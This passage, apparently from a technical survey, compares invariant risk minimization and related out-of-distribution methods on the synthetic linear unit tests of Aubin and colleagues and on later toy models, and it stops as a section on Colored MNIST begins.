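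## Simulation: the six linear unit tests

Aubin and colleagues created a suite of problems that researchers often use to compare training methods in simulation. They named it after the unit tests of software engineering, which are small checks that each cover one function of a program. The suite builds on an experiment from the original IRM paper.

### The first synthetic regressions

Arjovsky and colleagues first tested IRM on a ten-dimensional version of their three-equation example, in which random normal weights link the variables. The learner receives 1,000 examples from each of three environments, with noise levels $e$ of 0.2, 2 and 5. The test has eight versions. In four of them, the noise in the target has standard deviation $e$ and the noise in the effects has standard deviation 1, and in the other four these values are swapped. The versions also differ in whether there is a hidden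 variable and whether the inputs are rotated.

(The paper calls the target noise "homoskedastic", meaning constant, in the versions where it varies, and "heteroskedastic" where it is constant. The two labels appear to have changed places.)

The experiment scores the learned weights instead of the predictions. After undoing any rotation, Arjovsky and colleagues calculate the causal error, which is the average squared difference between the learned and true weights on $X_1$. The non-causal error is the size of the learned weights on $X_2$, which should be zero.

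IRM estimated both the causal and the non-causal weights most accurately in all eight versions, and in most of them its errors were orders of magnitude smaller than ERM's. Invariant causal prediction had small non-causal errors but large causal ones, because it rejected most of the inputs, including true causes.

The original paper shows these results only as a chart. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020), which introduced V-REx, reran the experiment with seven repeats and gives figures for IRM and for REx, its own method of making the risks equal across environments. These are the mean squared errors of the weights in three of the versions without rotation:

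| Version | IRM, causal | IRM, non-causal | REx, causal | REx, non-causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in the effects varies | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| Noise in the effects varies, hidden variable | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Noise in the target varies | 0.005 | 0.103 | 0.039 | 19.15 |

The paper explains the failure in the last row with a one-dimensional version. Let $w$ be the weight from $X_1$ to $Y$ and $v$ the weight from $Y$ to $X_2$. The predictor $\alpha X_1 + \beta X_2$ then has the mean squared error

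$$\left(\alpha + w(\beta v - 1)\right)^2\sigma_1^2 + (\beta v - 1)^2\sigma_Y^2 + \beta^2\sigma_2^2$$

where $\sigma_1^2$, $\sigma_Y^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ are the noise variances of $X_1$, $Y$ and $X_2$. If only $\sigma_2^2$ changes between environments, the error stays constant only when $\beta = 0$. Minimizing the rest gives $\alpha = w$, the causal rule. But if only $\sigma_Y^2$ changes, a constant error requires $\beta = 1/v$, and the best remaining choice is $\alpha = 0$. REx then predicts from the effect alone. When $v$ is small, $1/v$ is large, which may be why the non-causal error is so high. Subtracting the variance of the target from each environment's risk did not fix the problem and made the results worse when only the noise in the effects varied.

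In the rotated versions, the rerun's non-causal error is exactly zero for both methods, even where REx has a causal error of 7.76. The zeros are probably an artifact, because no single input has a true weight of zero after a rotation, and a script that identifies non-causal inputs by their zero weights would count every input as causal. The numbers fit this explanation. A rotation does not change the average squared error over all the weights, and in the last row of the table that average is 0.05 for IRM and 9.6 for REx. The rotated version of the same task has similar errors, 0.04 and 7.8, so rotation seems to have made little difference to either method.

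### Protocol and methods

Aubin and colleagues' suite has three basic problems, called Examples 1, 2 and 3, and a scrambled version of each. By default, each of the three environments (E0, E1 and E2) has 10,000 data points with five invariant and five spurious features.

For each method and problem, the experiment proceeds as follows:

1. Sample training, validation and test data for every environment. In the test data, shuffle the spurious features across examples.
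2. Draw 20 random settings of the hyperparameters, such as the learning rate and the penalty weight.
3. Train one model per setting with 10,000 steps of Adam, a form of gradient descent that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Every step uses all the training data.
4. Keep the model with the lowest error on the validation data from all environments, and measure its test error.
5. Repeat the whole process 50 times with new data.

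The comparison includes ERM, IRMv1, an oracle and two methods that work with the gradients of the individual environments. Inter-environmental gradient alignment (IGA), which Koyama and Yamaguchi proposed in 2020, penalizes differences between these gradients. With $\theta$ for the model's weights and $\bar g$ for the average gradient, its objective can be written as

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{E}\sum_e R^e(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{E}\sum_e \left\lVert \nabla R^e(\theta) - \bar g(\theta) \right\rVert^2$$

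AND-mask, which Parascandolo and colleagues proposed in the same year, changes the update instead of the objective. At each step, it updates a weight only if the gradient for that weight has the same sign in most environments.

### Example 1: regression from causes and effects

The first problem is another enlarged version of the three-equation example:

$$x_{\text{inv}} \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_e^2 I), \qquad \tilde y \sim \mathcal{N}(W_{yx}\,x_{\text{inv}}, \sigma_e^2 I), \qquad x_{\text{spu}} \sim \mathcal{N}(W_{xy}\,\tilde y, I), \qquad y = \frac{2}{d}\sum_i \tilde y_i$$

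The entries of $W_{yx}$ and $W_{xy}$ are random normal draws, $\tilde y$ has five coordinates, and there are $d = 10$ inputs. The paper gives $\sigma_e^2$ as 0.1, 1.5 and 2 in the three environments.

This problem distinguishes IRM's idea of invariance from others. The distribution of $x_{\text{inv}}$ changes between environments, so a method that selects features with a stable distribution would discard it. The noise in the target also changes, which violates the assumption of invariant causal prediction. But the best prediction of the target from $x_{\text{inv}}$ is the same in every environment.

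These are the mean squared errors on test data:

| Method | E0 | E1 | E2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.05 | 11.27 | 19.93 |
| AND-mask | 0.11 | 11.39 | 20.28 |
| IRMv1 | 0.20 | 11.98 | 21.27 |
| ERM | 1.62 | 14.25 | 24.22 |
| IGA | 4.47 | 18.46 | 29.48 |

Excess error over the oracle is a better measure than the ratio of the two errors. ERM's excess is 1.6 in E0 and 4.3 in E2, and IRMv1's is 0.15 and 1.3. As a ratio, ERM's error is 32 times the oracle's in E0 but only 22% higher in E2. This exaggerates the contrast because E0 has almost no noise, so any reliance on the spurious features dominates the error there.

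IGA did worse than ERM, and the original three-equation example shows why. For the predictor $b_1X_1 + b_2X_2$ with $s = b_1 + b_2$, half the gradient of the squared error is

$$\left(\; (s-1)\,\sigma^2, \quad (s-1)\,\sigma^2 + (b_2-1)\,\sigma^2 + b_2 \;\right)$$

The gradient is the same for every $\sigma^2$ only if $s = 1$ and $b_2 = 1$, which is the rule $\hat Y = X_2$. IGA's penalty therefore favors the purely spurious predictor, the same one that REx selects when the target noise varies. At the correct rule $\hat Y = X_1$, the second component of the gradient is $-\sigma^2$, or −10 in one environment and −20 in the other, so the penalty is large. IRMv1 does not have this problem because it measures only the effect of rescaling the prediction. The correct rule gives $X_2$ no weight, so rescaling its prediction does not involve the second component.

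Scrambling had almost no effect on IRMv1, whose errors became 0.19, 11.92 and 21.08. AND-mask's error fell slightly in E0, to 0.07, but its excess over the oracle's error rose from 0.1 to 0.9 in E1 and from 0.35 to about 1.5 in E2.

### Are the noise levels variances or standard deviations?

The oracle's errors do not match the printed equations. If $y$ is the average of five coordinates, each with noise of variance $\sigma_e^2$, the lowest possible error is $\sigma_e^2/5$. This gives 0.02, 0.3 and 0.4 in the three environments, far below the reported 11.27 and 19.93 in E1 and E2.

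The errors do match a slightly different problem, in which $y$ is the *sum* of the five coordinates and the numbers 0.1, 1.5 and 2 are standard deviations:

$$5 \times 0.1^2 = 0.05, \qquad 5 \times 1.5^2 = 11.25, \qquad 5 \times 2^2 = 20$$

All three values agree with the oracle's errors to within sampling noise, so the experiments almost certainly used standard deviations where the paper's notation indicates variances. The discrepancy does not affect the ranking of the methods in Example 1, but it considerably changes the difficulty of Example 3 and matters for anyone who rebuilds the suite from the printed equations.

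### Example 2: cows and camels

The second problem imitates the animal photographs. Let $s_e$ be the share of cows in environment $e$, and $p_e$ the probability that an animal appears on its usual background, grass for cows and sand for camels. The features are

$$x_{\text{inv}} = 0.01\,(\pm\mathbf{1} + \text{noise}), \qquad x_{\text{spu}} = \pm\mathbf{1} + \text{noise}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. The sign is positive for a cow in the first equation and for grass in the second. The label is 1 if the invariant features have a positive sum and 0 otherwise. The values of $p_e$ are 0.95, 0.97 and 0.99, and those of $s_e$ are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7.

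A perfect classifier exists because the invariant features determine the label exactly, but their small scale makes it hard to learn. Suppose a logistic classifier uses only the background, which predicts the label correctly 97% of the time. Its best log-odds are about $\pm3.5$, which requires a weight of about 0.7 on each of the five spurious features. To correct the prediction for a cow on sand, the invariant features must contribute more than 3.5 in the other direction. Their sum is only about 0.05, so each would need a weight above 70. Adam changes a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so at a rate of 0.001 it can move a weight by only about 10 in 10,000 steps.

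The oracle had no errors, while every other method misclassified between 40% and 50% of the test examples. Those error rates are close to what a classifier would get by looking only at the background. In E0, 30% of the animals are cows and 32% of the backgrounds are grass. After shuffling, the background is independent of the animal, so the background rule errs with probability

$$0.30 \times 0.68 + 0.70 \times 0.32 = 0.428$$

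The same calculation for the other environments gives this comparison:

| Environment | Background rule, calculated | IRMv1 | ERM | Always the more common animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | 42.8% | 43% | 40% | 30% |
| E1 | 50.0% | 50% | 47% | 50% |
| E2 | 42.2% | 42% | 40% | 30% |

IRMv1 and IGA matched the background rule almost exactly. ERM made slightly fewer errors, so it must have used the animal features to some extent. In E0 and E2, all the methods did worse than a program that always names the more common animal.

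The oracle trained with the same optimizer for the same number of steps, so the optimizer can find the animal features. But the oracle has an easier task because its backgrounds are random and receive almost no weight, so even small weights on the animal features give the correct sign.

The invariance methods have little basis for rejecting the background here. It predicts the label in the same direction in every environment, so AND-mask does not block it at the start of training. According to the theory of Ahuja and colleagues, because the invariant features are fully informative, IRM's constraint does not exclude classifiers that combine both groups of features.

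Aubin and colleagues also warn that a classifier with many spurious inputs could reach zero training error by using them alone. This cannot explain the default results, because about 900 of the 30,000 training animals are on the wrong background, and the five background features cannot distinguish a cow on sand from a camel on sand.

Scrambling raised ERM's errors to 43%, 50% and 42%, the same as the background rule's. A likely reason is that Adam's separate step sizes partly compensate for small features that have their own columns. After a rotation, every column contains both small and large features, so this advantage disappears.

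### Example 3: a small invariant margin

The third problem is the Gaussian model with weak invariant features and strong spurious ones. The label is a fair coin flip, and

$$x_{\text{inv}} \sim \mathcal{N}(\pm\gamma,\, 0.1), \qquad x_{\text{spu}} \sim \mathcal{N}(\pm\mu_e,\, 0.1)$$

where the label determines both signs. Every coordinate of $\gamma$ is 0.1. The vector $\mu_e$ is a random draw from a standard normal distribution, with a separate draw for each environment. Here the label produces both groups of features, so the best predictor for the worst case is not a causal one, as Aubin and colleagues point out.

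The noise level determines how well the invariant features predict the label. The vector $\gamma$ has length $0.1\sqrt5 = 0.224$. If 0.1 is the variance, as the notation indicates, the standard deviation is 0.316, and the best invariant classifier is correct with probability $F(0.71)$, an error of 24%. If 0.1 is the standard deviation, the probability is $F(2.24)$, an error of 1.3%. The paper reports an oracle error of 0.00, which rules out 24%. An error of 1.3% would round to 0.01 rather than 0.00, but together with the evidence from Example 1, the reported error strongly favors reading 0.1 as the standard deviation. This reading also fits the paper's comment that the invariant features "forcefully" incur "a small amount" of error.

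The spurious features usually separate the classes almost perfectly within an environment, since a typical $\mu_e$ is about 22 standard deviations long. A learning algorithm therefore has to select a classifier with slightly higher training error to get one that works in every environment.

ERM, IGA and IRMv1 all had errors between 46% and 49%, close to chance. The theory predicts this result for IRMv1. With five spurious dimensions and three environments, there is a spurious direction whose mean is the same in all three environments. The mean along this direction is typically about ten standard deviations from zero, compared with 2.2 for the invariant features. Even a perfect optimizer would select this direction, so the default version of Example 3 does not show whether IRMv1 approximates IRM well.

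AND-mask had average errors of 32% to 36%, with a spread of 22 percentage points across repeats. Some repeats solving the problem and the rest performing at chance would produce similar numbers. If 30% solved it, the average error would be 35% and the standard deviation 23 points.

The way AND-mask works makes this plausible. Suppose all the weights start at zero and a weight is updated only if its gradient has the same sign in all three environments. The sign of the first gradient for a spurious weight depends on the corresponding coordinate of $\mu_e$. Three random signs match with probability 1/4, so AND-mask blocks all five spurious features with probability $(3/4)^5$, or 24%. The invariant features always pass because their signs never change. In the remaining 76% of cases, at least one spurious feature also passes, and even one is usually much stronger than all the invariant features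 together.

The argument depends on the spurious features being in separate columns. After scrambling, the larger spurious features mostly determine each input, and AND-mask can no longer block them without also blocking the invariant ones. AND-mask's errors rose to between 45% and 49%.

### More environments and more spurious features

Aubin and colleagues then varied the number of environments from two to ten, keeping five spurious dimensions. In Example 1, IRMv1 and AND-mask stayed close to the oracle, with or without scrambling. The added environments have noise levels of up to 10, which raises even the oracle's average error, so only the gap between a method's error and the oracle's can be compared across different numbers of environments.

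In Example 3, both methods came close to the best possible error with about six environments. For IRMv1, this agrees with the threshold of Rosenfeld and colleagues, and IRMv1 also reached this level on the scrambled version. AND-mask instead improved because six random signs all agree with probability only 1/32, which raises the chance of blocking all five spurious features from 24% to 85%. It again failed on the scrambled version, where adding environments did not help.

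On Example 2, by contrast, ERM did better than both IRMv1 and AND-mask, and IGA was the only method to improve greatly with more environments. IGA's advantage disappeared on the scrambled version, and it was otherwise no better than ERM.

The last experiment kept three environments and five invariant dimensions but varied the number of spurious dimensions. In Example 1, extra spurious features did not harm the performance of IRMv1 or AND-mask. This fits the earlier gradient calculation, in which two environments differing only in noise level removed any number of spurious features at once. IGA's performance collapsed with even one spurious feature.

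In Example 3, every method got worse as the number of spurious dimensions grew. Each environment has its own random spurious means, so more dimensions leave more directions that look stable. Every method also got worse in Example 2, but only until there were as many spurious dimensions as invariant ones.

Aubin and colleagues concluded that none of the three alternatives to ERM passes all six tests. Later methods have done better on some synthetic problems, and Wang and colleagues report that their subspace recovery algorithms outperform IRM.

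### How the choice of hyperparameters affects the results

The validation data come from the training environments, so they keep the spurious correlation. Only the test data have shuffled spurious features. The protocol therefore selects the model that predicts best while the spurious features are still useful. This matters most for methods with a penalty weight.

In the three-equation example, the pooled ERM predictor has less than a tenth of the invariant rule's error in both training environments. A penalty weight of zero, which turns IRMv1 into ERM, would always score best in this kind of validation. IRMv1's good results on Example 1 therefore depend partly on the range of penalty weights in the search. If the range includes weights that are too small, running more trials could make the selected model worse, because the search would be more likely to try one of those weights.

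Example 3 has the same problem on a smaller scale, since the invariant classifier has a validation error of about 1.3% and a spurious one can have almost none. But in Example 2, validation favors the invariant classifier, which makes no validation errors, while the background rule errs on 5%, 3% and 1% of the validation examples in the three environments. The selection rule therefore cannot explain the failures on Example 2, since it would have selected a good model if any of the 20 trials had produced one.

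The protocol is arguably realistic, because a user with no data from new environments has nothing else to validate on, and a method that needs such data has a practical weakness. But the results measure an objective together with a selection rule, so a poor score does not prove that the objective is poor.

Holding out a whole environment for validation is an alternative, but it helps only if the spurious features are less useful there than in training. Arjovsky and colleagues chose IRM's penalty weight in their regression experiments with the environment $e = 5$. In a one-dimensional version with all link weights equal to 1, pooled least squares on the other two environments has an error of about 3.2 at $e = 5$, whether the noise that varies is in the target or in its effect. The invariant rule has an error of 1 if that noise is in the effect, so validation correctly selects it, but an error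 of 25 if the noise is in the target, so validation selects the spurious predictor.

The test data come from the same environments as the training data, apart from the shuffling, so the invariant features have the same distribution in both. A method could therefore pass all six tests and still fail when the invariant features move outside the training range.

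## Simulation: later methods compared on toy data

Several later papers reran the unit tests of Aubin and colleagues with new objectives, and others built their own toy models. Most of the new methods succeeded under the conditions they were designed for. However, scores from different papers are hard to compare because the methods were tuned differently and received different information.

### The information bottleneck on the unit tests

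In 2021, Ahuja and colleagues tested their bottleneck methods under the original protocol with three and six training environments. The scores below are mean squared errors for Example 1 and error rates for the other two examples, averaged over environments.

| Problem | Environments | ERM | IB-ERM | IRM | IB-IRM | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 3 | 13.36 | 12.96 | 11.15 | 11.68 | 10.42 |
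| Example 1 | 6 | 33.74 | 32.03 | 23.04 | 25.66 | 22.21 |
| Example 2 | 3 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Example 2 | 6 | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| Example 3 | 3 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| Example 3 | 6 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.01 |

Example 2, the cows and camels, has fully informative invariant features, which is the case the bottleneck was designed for. Both bottleneck methods solved it with three environments. With six, IB-ERM still had an error of only 0.02, but IB-IRM's error rose to 0.43, with a standard deviation of 0.11 across repeats. Three successes in 50 runs would produce these figures if the other 47 runs had IRM's error of 0.46. The guarantee for IB-IRM in this case does not depend on the number of environments, so the cause is probably the training or tuning. Ahuja and colleagues discuss a similar shortfall on image data and suggest that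 better tuning would put more weight on the bottleneck term.

No method solved Example 3 with three environments, as the theory predicts for five spurious dimensions. With six environments, the smallest number at which IRM can succeed, IRM's error fell to 0.14, with a standard deviation of 0.18. ERM also improved. With six random means in five dimensions, a spurious direction that points to the correct class in every environment still exists with probability 31/32. But it may separate the classes only weakly in some environments, so using the invariant features lowers the training loss more than it does with three environments.

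In Example 1, the bottleneck made IRM worse. IRM's excess error over the oracle was 0.73 with three environments and 0.83 with six, while IB-IRM's was 1.26 and 3.45. A variance penalty has this effect in regression because it shrinks the predictions. For one feature with true weight $w^*$, minimizing the squared error plus $\gamma$ times the variance of the prediction gives the weight

$$w = \frac{w^*}{1+\gamma}$$

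which is too small for any positive $\gamma$, even if the feature is invariant.

### Subspace recovery and a modified Example 3

In 2022, Wang and colleagues tested ISR-Mean and ISR-Cov on Examples 2 and 3 and their scrambled versions. Both methods search for input directions free of spurious features, then fit a classifier. The tests used the original dimensions and two to ten environments.

On Example 3, ISR-Mean matched the oracle once there were more than five environments, as its theorem predicts. IRM needed more environments to do so. Example 3 is not a proper test of ISR-Cov, which requires the spurious variances to differ between environments, because all the features there have a standard deviation of 0.1. (This description, together with the oracle's error of 0.01 in the table above, supports the earlier conclusion that 0.1 is a standard deviation and not a variance.)

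Wang and colleagues therefore modified the problem by drawing the standard deviation of the spurious features in each environment uniformly between 0.1 and 0.3. ISR-Cov then matched the oracle with only two environments, while the other methods performed much as they had on the original problem. Two environments with similar variances would make ISR-Cov sensitive to sampling noise, so the version in these tests combines the subspaces from several pairs of environments.

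Both methods also matched the oracle on Example 2 with few environments. In that example, the share of cows changes between environments but the features of a cow do not, so the assumption behind subspace recovery holds. Feature scale may also have helped ISR-Cov. The animal features are 100 times smaller than the background features, so their covariances are about 10,000 times smaller. ISR-Cov keeps the directions whose covariances differ least between environments, and these would tend to be the animal features even if the backgrounds were equally stable.

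### Better tuning and a revised suite

*Enhancing Unit-Tests for Invariance Discovery* (De Bartolomeis, Orvieto and Parascandolo, 2022) showed that established algorithms could solve one of the original problems with better hyperparameter tuning alone. Tuning can help most in Example 2, because validation favors the correct classifier there but not in Example 3 with three environments.

De Bartolomeis and colleagues also proposed an enhanced version of the suite. AND-mask did best on it among the algorithms they evaluated, although they limit this claim to the hyperparameters they searched. In the original comparison, AND-mask had failed on Example 2 and on the scrambled version of Example 3. Parascandolo also helped develop AND-mask, so an independent replication would be useful.

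### Conditioning on the label

IRM requires the average label for a given output to be the same in every environment. Huh and Baidya reversed the two in 2022 and required the average output for a given label to be the same:

$$\mathbb{E}_e[f(X) \mid Y] = \mathbb{E}_{e'}[f(X) \mid Y] \quad \text{for all environments } e, e'$$

This principle is called MRI, for "Mirror Reflected IRM". IRM requires that a slight change in the predictions have zero effect on the risk in each environment. MRI requires that a slight change in the labels have the same effect on the risk in every environment.

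The practical version, MRI-v1, only requires $\mathbb{E}_e[f(X)Y]$ to be equal across environments, the constraint described earlier for the two-bit model. With balanced labels of $\pm1$, this quantity is half the difference between the average outputs for the two classes. MRI-v1 therefore does not exclude a feature whose averages for both classes shift by the same amount between environments.

Their Theorem 5.1 concerns a linear predictor with weights $w_i$ on the invariant features $z_i$ and $w_s$ on the spurious features $z_s$. The constraint says that

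$$w_i \cdot \mathbb{E}[z_i Y] + w_s \cdot \mathbb{E}_e[z_s Y]$$

must be the same in every environment. The first term does not change, so $w_s$ must be perpendicular to every difference between environments in $\mathbb{E}_e[z_s Y]$. If there are more environments than spurious dimensions, and they are in general position, only $w_s = 0$ satisfies this. The proof needs neither binary labels nor normally distributed noise, but the number of environments is the same as for IRM. In the earlier example with spurious means $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$, MRI-v1 also fails to exclude the direction $(1,1)$.

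Huh and Baidya compared the two methods on a small regression problem in which the target is a random point on a circle. The invariant feature equals the target with probability 0.75 and is otherwise another random point. The spurious feature works the same way, with probabilities of 1 and 0.8 in the two training environments and 0 at test time. Solving the equations gives these weights and mean squared errors:

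| Predictor | Weight on invariant feature | Weight on spurious feature | Average training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.26 | 0.72 | 0.15 | 1.20 |
| IRMv1 constraint, lowest-loss solution | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| MRI-v1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

As in the two-bit failure case, a predictor that uses the spurious feature satisfies IRMv1's constraint and has a lower training loss than the invariant rule. MRI-v1, by contrast, has only one optimum.

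The difference also affected training when Huh and Baidya ran gradient descent from several starting points with a penalty weight of 50,000. Most of the IRMv1 runs did not reach the invariant rule, while every MRI-v1 run did. They also tried a relaxed IRMv1 that requires the gradients to be equal across environments, but not necessarily zero. Some runs approached the invariant solutions at first, but all ended at a spurious one.

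### Nearly identical environments

Methods that compare environments have little to work with when the environments are almost the same. Yoshida and Slavakis studied this case in 2025 with a regression on five invariant and five spurious features:

$$x_{\text{inv}} \sim \mathcal{N}(0, e^2 I), \qquad y = \sum_i x_{\text{inv},i} + \mathcal{N}(0,1), \qquad x_{\text{spu}} = y\mathbf{1} + \mathcal{N}(0, e^2 I)$$

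The simulation had two training environments with 1,000 examples each. One always had $e = 0.2$, and the other had $e = 2$, 1 or 0.6.

Let $J_e$ be their basic penalty from the earlier discussion, the average squared gradient of the individual examples in an environment. The worst-case version of the method computes

$$(1 - \alpha|\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}|)\,\max_e J_e + \alpha \sum_e J_e$$

where $\alpha$ may be negative. With two environments and $\alpha = -10$, this equals $11J_{\max} - 10J_{\min}$. The result is the penalty for an artificial environment that lies beyond the worse of the two real ones, in the direction in which they differ. A second version adds the variance of $J_e$ across environments to the sum.

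The table gives the causal error followed by the non-causal error, as in the original IRM regressions:

| Second environment | IRMv1 | Variance version | Worst-case version |
|---|---|---|---|
| $e = 2$ | 0.49 / 0.21 | 0.41 / 0.22 | 0.22 / 0.13 |
| $e = 1$ | 0.80 / 0.46 | 0.50 / 0.36 | 0.22 / 0.21 |
| $e = 0.6$ | 1.42 / 0.69 | 1.15 / 0.58 | 1.01 / 0.56 |

The worst-case version had the lowest errors throughout. But a predictor that always outputs zero would have a causal error of 1 and a non-causal error of 0, and no method beat that in the last row. Adding similar environments did not help IRMv1. With five environments between $e = 0.1$ and $e = 0.5$, its errors were 1.18 and 0.57, compared with 0.74 and 0.37 for the worst-case version.

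The first row is weak evidence because each figure is an average of only three runs. IRMv1's causal error had a standard deviation of 0.84. Two nearly perfect runs and one failure would produce these numbers, as well as those for the worst-case version.

The range of penalty weights may also explain part of IRMv1's decline. In the model as printed, the weight must exceed about 4, 37 and 275 in the three rows before the correct rule has a lower IRMv1 objective than pooled least squares. Yoshida and Slavakis tried only weights of 1 and 10. The new penalties had a wider effective range, since $\alpha = -10$ multiplies the largest $J_e$ by 11.

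The correct rule also does not minimize the new objective in this model. As in the two-bit failure case, label noise gives the correct rule a large penalty. The rule's $J_e$ is $20e^2$, which is 0.8 at $e = 0.2$ and 80 at $e = 2$. Pooled least squares has a $J_e of about 0.6 and 41 at the same values, and also a lower loss, so its objective is lower for every penalty weight. The same holds in the other two rows. The new penalties may still bring the weights closer to the correct ones than IRMv1 does, but a stronger penalty would not recover them exactly.

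### Measuring the unstable variable

A learner that can measure the source of the instability does not need several environments. *Invariant Feature Extraction Through Conditional Independence and the Optimal Transport Barycenter Problem* takes this approach for normally distributed data. In its toy model, introduced earlier, the inputs are $X_1 = Z + \text{noise}$ and $X_2 = Y - Z + \text{noise}$, and the correlation $\rho$ between the nuisance variable $Z$ and the target $Y$ changes between environments.

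The method looks for a feature $W$ that is independent of $Z$ given $Y$. It first removes from $Z$ everything that $Y$ explains, while changing $Z$ as little as possible. This is an example of optimal transport, which turns one distribution into another with the least total change. For normal distributions, the solution is the residual from a linear regression of $Z$ on $Y$, which in the toy model is $Z_Y = Z - \rho Y$.

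With standardized inputs, the method then chooses a direction $a$ of length 1 that maximizes

$$(1-\lambda)(a \cdot C)^2 - \lambda(a \cdot D)^2$$

Here $C$ contains the inputs' covariances with the standardized target, and $D$ contains their covariances with the standardized $Z_Y$. The solution is the leading eigenvector of $(1-\lambda)CC^\top - \lambda DD^\top$, so the method doesn't need iterative training, which could stop at a poor solution. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives least squares, and values close to 1 nearly eliminate the dependence on $Z$.

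In the toy model, the covariance of $\alpha X_1 + \beta X_2$ with $Z_Y$ is $(\alpha - \beta)(1-\rho^2)$, which is zero only if the two weights are equal. Suppose that $\rho = 0.8$ in training, $Y$ and $Z$ have variance 1, and each input has noise of variance 0.25. Least squares gives $0.72X_1 + 0.53X_2$. Its error is 0.31 in training and 0.61 when $\rho$ changes to −0.8. The best predictor with equal weights is $0.67(X_1 + X_2)$, and its error is 0.33 for both values of $\rho$.

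The learner needs $Z$ only during training. If $Z$ is unavailable, a variable correlated with it can replace it, provided that this variable affects the inputs only through $Y$ and $Z$. With several nuisance variables, the substitutes must correlate with all of them. The method also assumes that the distribution of the inputs given $Y$ and $Z$ stays the same, so it does not protect against unmeasured unstable variables.

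### Groups missing from the list

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which minimizes the largest loss among specified groups of training data, has a related weakness when the list of groups is incomplete. In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) proved that there is always at least one group for which, if it is omitted, either the ERM solution is already optimal for group DRO on the remaining groups or some group DRO solution has a higher loss than ERM on the omitted group. They also illustrated the failure with synthetic data under several parameter settings.

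The Gaussian model shows how large the effect can be. Take three equally common groups with balanced labels, unit variances and one invariant feature with $\mu_c = 1$. The spurious feature has a mean of 1 in group A, 2 in group B and −2 in group C. With the error rate as the loss, the accuracies are:

| Method | Spurious weight relative to invariant weight | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
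| ERM on all the data | 0.085 | 86.0% | 87.8% | 79.6% |
| Group DRO, list contains A and B | 1 | 92.1% | 98.3% | 24.0% |
| Group DRO, list contains all three | 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |

Examples from group C limit the weight ERM puts on the spurious feature, even though nothing identifies them as a group. Group DRO with the short list leaves out their loss, and the spurious feature is useful in both listed groups, so it gets as much weight as the invariant one. With the complete list, group DRO returns the optimal invariant predictor.

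Some omissions are harmless, which is consistent with the proof by Gourabathina and colleagues. Omitting group B from the complete list, for example, would change nothing here, because groups A and C alone force the spurious weight to zero.

### What makes the comparisons unfair

Papers often compare a new method with baselines that have not been retuned. For Example 1 with three environments, the errors that Ahuja and colleagues report for ERM, IRM and the oracle are exactly the averages of the per-environment scores Aubin and colleagues had published. Reusing the protocol makes the results comparable but preserves any weakness in the original tuning, and the result of De Bartolomeis and colleagues suggests that such weaknesses matter.

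The choice of optimizer can have a similar effect. Huh and Baidya also trained both methods with an augmented Lagrangian, which adjusts a multiplier for each constraint during training instead of relying on a large penalty weight. On a classification task with synthetic images of waves, this raised IRMv1's test accuracy from 52% to 77%, and MRI-v1's only from 85% to 86%. Most of the gap between the two methods under the usual penalty therefore came from how IRMv1 was optimized.

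Yoshida and Slavakis chose their hyperparameters for the regression using data from the training environments, but for colored digits they used data from the test environment. Their results on the two tasks therefore measure different things, because a user without data from the new environment could not repeat the procedure for colored digits.

Wang and colleagues' algorithms must be given the number of invariant dimensions, which is five here. IRM and ERM do not need it. Setting this number too low would do little harm in Example 3, where keeping four of the five invariant directions would typically raise the error from 1.3% to about 2.3%. Setting it to six would be riskier because it would let in a spurious direction, which ERM would then use if it helped on the training data. Measurements of $Z$ and lists of groups are also extra information.

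Few papers report all six tests. *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem?* (2020), which introduced IGA, covers Examples 2 and 3 and their scrambled versions. It omits Example 1 because in that example the distribution of the target given the invariant features changes between environments. This is a legitimate limit on the method's scope, but IGA also did worse than ERM on Example 1 in the original comparison. Wang and colleagues omit Example 1 because they study only classification, and their modified Example 3 meets a condition that their method requires.

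### Where each objective succeeds and fails

The following table combines the simulations with the exact calculations. "Enough environments" means more environments than spurious dimensions, in general position.

| Objective | Toy conditions where it succeeds | Toy conditions where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | Fully informative features, with every combination of values covered in training | Partially informative features and a correlation flip |
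| IRMv1 | Example 1; Gaussian model with enough environments | Example 2; too few or nearly identical environments; two-bit model with a very reliable invariant feature |
| V-REx | Regression where only the noise in the effects varies | Regression where the noise in the target varies |
| IGA | Large improvement on unscrambled Example 2 with many environments | Example 1; scrambled inputs |
| AND-mask | Example 1; unscrambled Example 3 with about six environments | Example 2; scrambled Example 3 |
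| IB-ERM | Example 2 | Examples 1 and 3 |
| IB-IRM | Example 2 with three environments | Example 2 with six environments, as tuned; Example 3 with three |
| ISR-Mean | Gaussian model with enough environments | Invariant features whose class means shift |
| ISR-Cov | Two environments with different spurious variances | Equal spurious variances |
| MRI-v1 | Linear models with enough environments and stable label and invariant features | Regression where the variance of the invariant features changes |
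| Extrapolated IRMv1 penalties | Smaller weight errors than IRMv1 in similar environments, without exact recovery | Two-bit failure case at ordinary penalty weights |
| Optimal transport method | One environment with a measured nuisance variable and normal distributions | Nuisance variable with no measurement or adequate substitute |
| Group DRO | A list that includes the groups where the correlation reverses | A reversed group missing from the list |

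## Do the toy results hold on images and text?

A network trained on images or text has to extract features from pixels or words before it can learn which ones to rely on, and nobody knows the equations that generate the data. The toy results largely hold when researchers insert a misleading cue or control its strength. On benchmarks of naturally collected data, invariance methods mostly lose their advantage, and researchers disagree about why.

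### Colored MNIST

Colored MNIST is the image task behind the two-bit model. A network must decide whether a colored handwritten digit from the MNIST collection is below five. At test time, the color matches the recorded label in only 10% of images, so a network that uses only color should be 10% accurate. A network that uses only shape should be at most 75% accurate, because a quarter of the labels are wrong.

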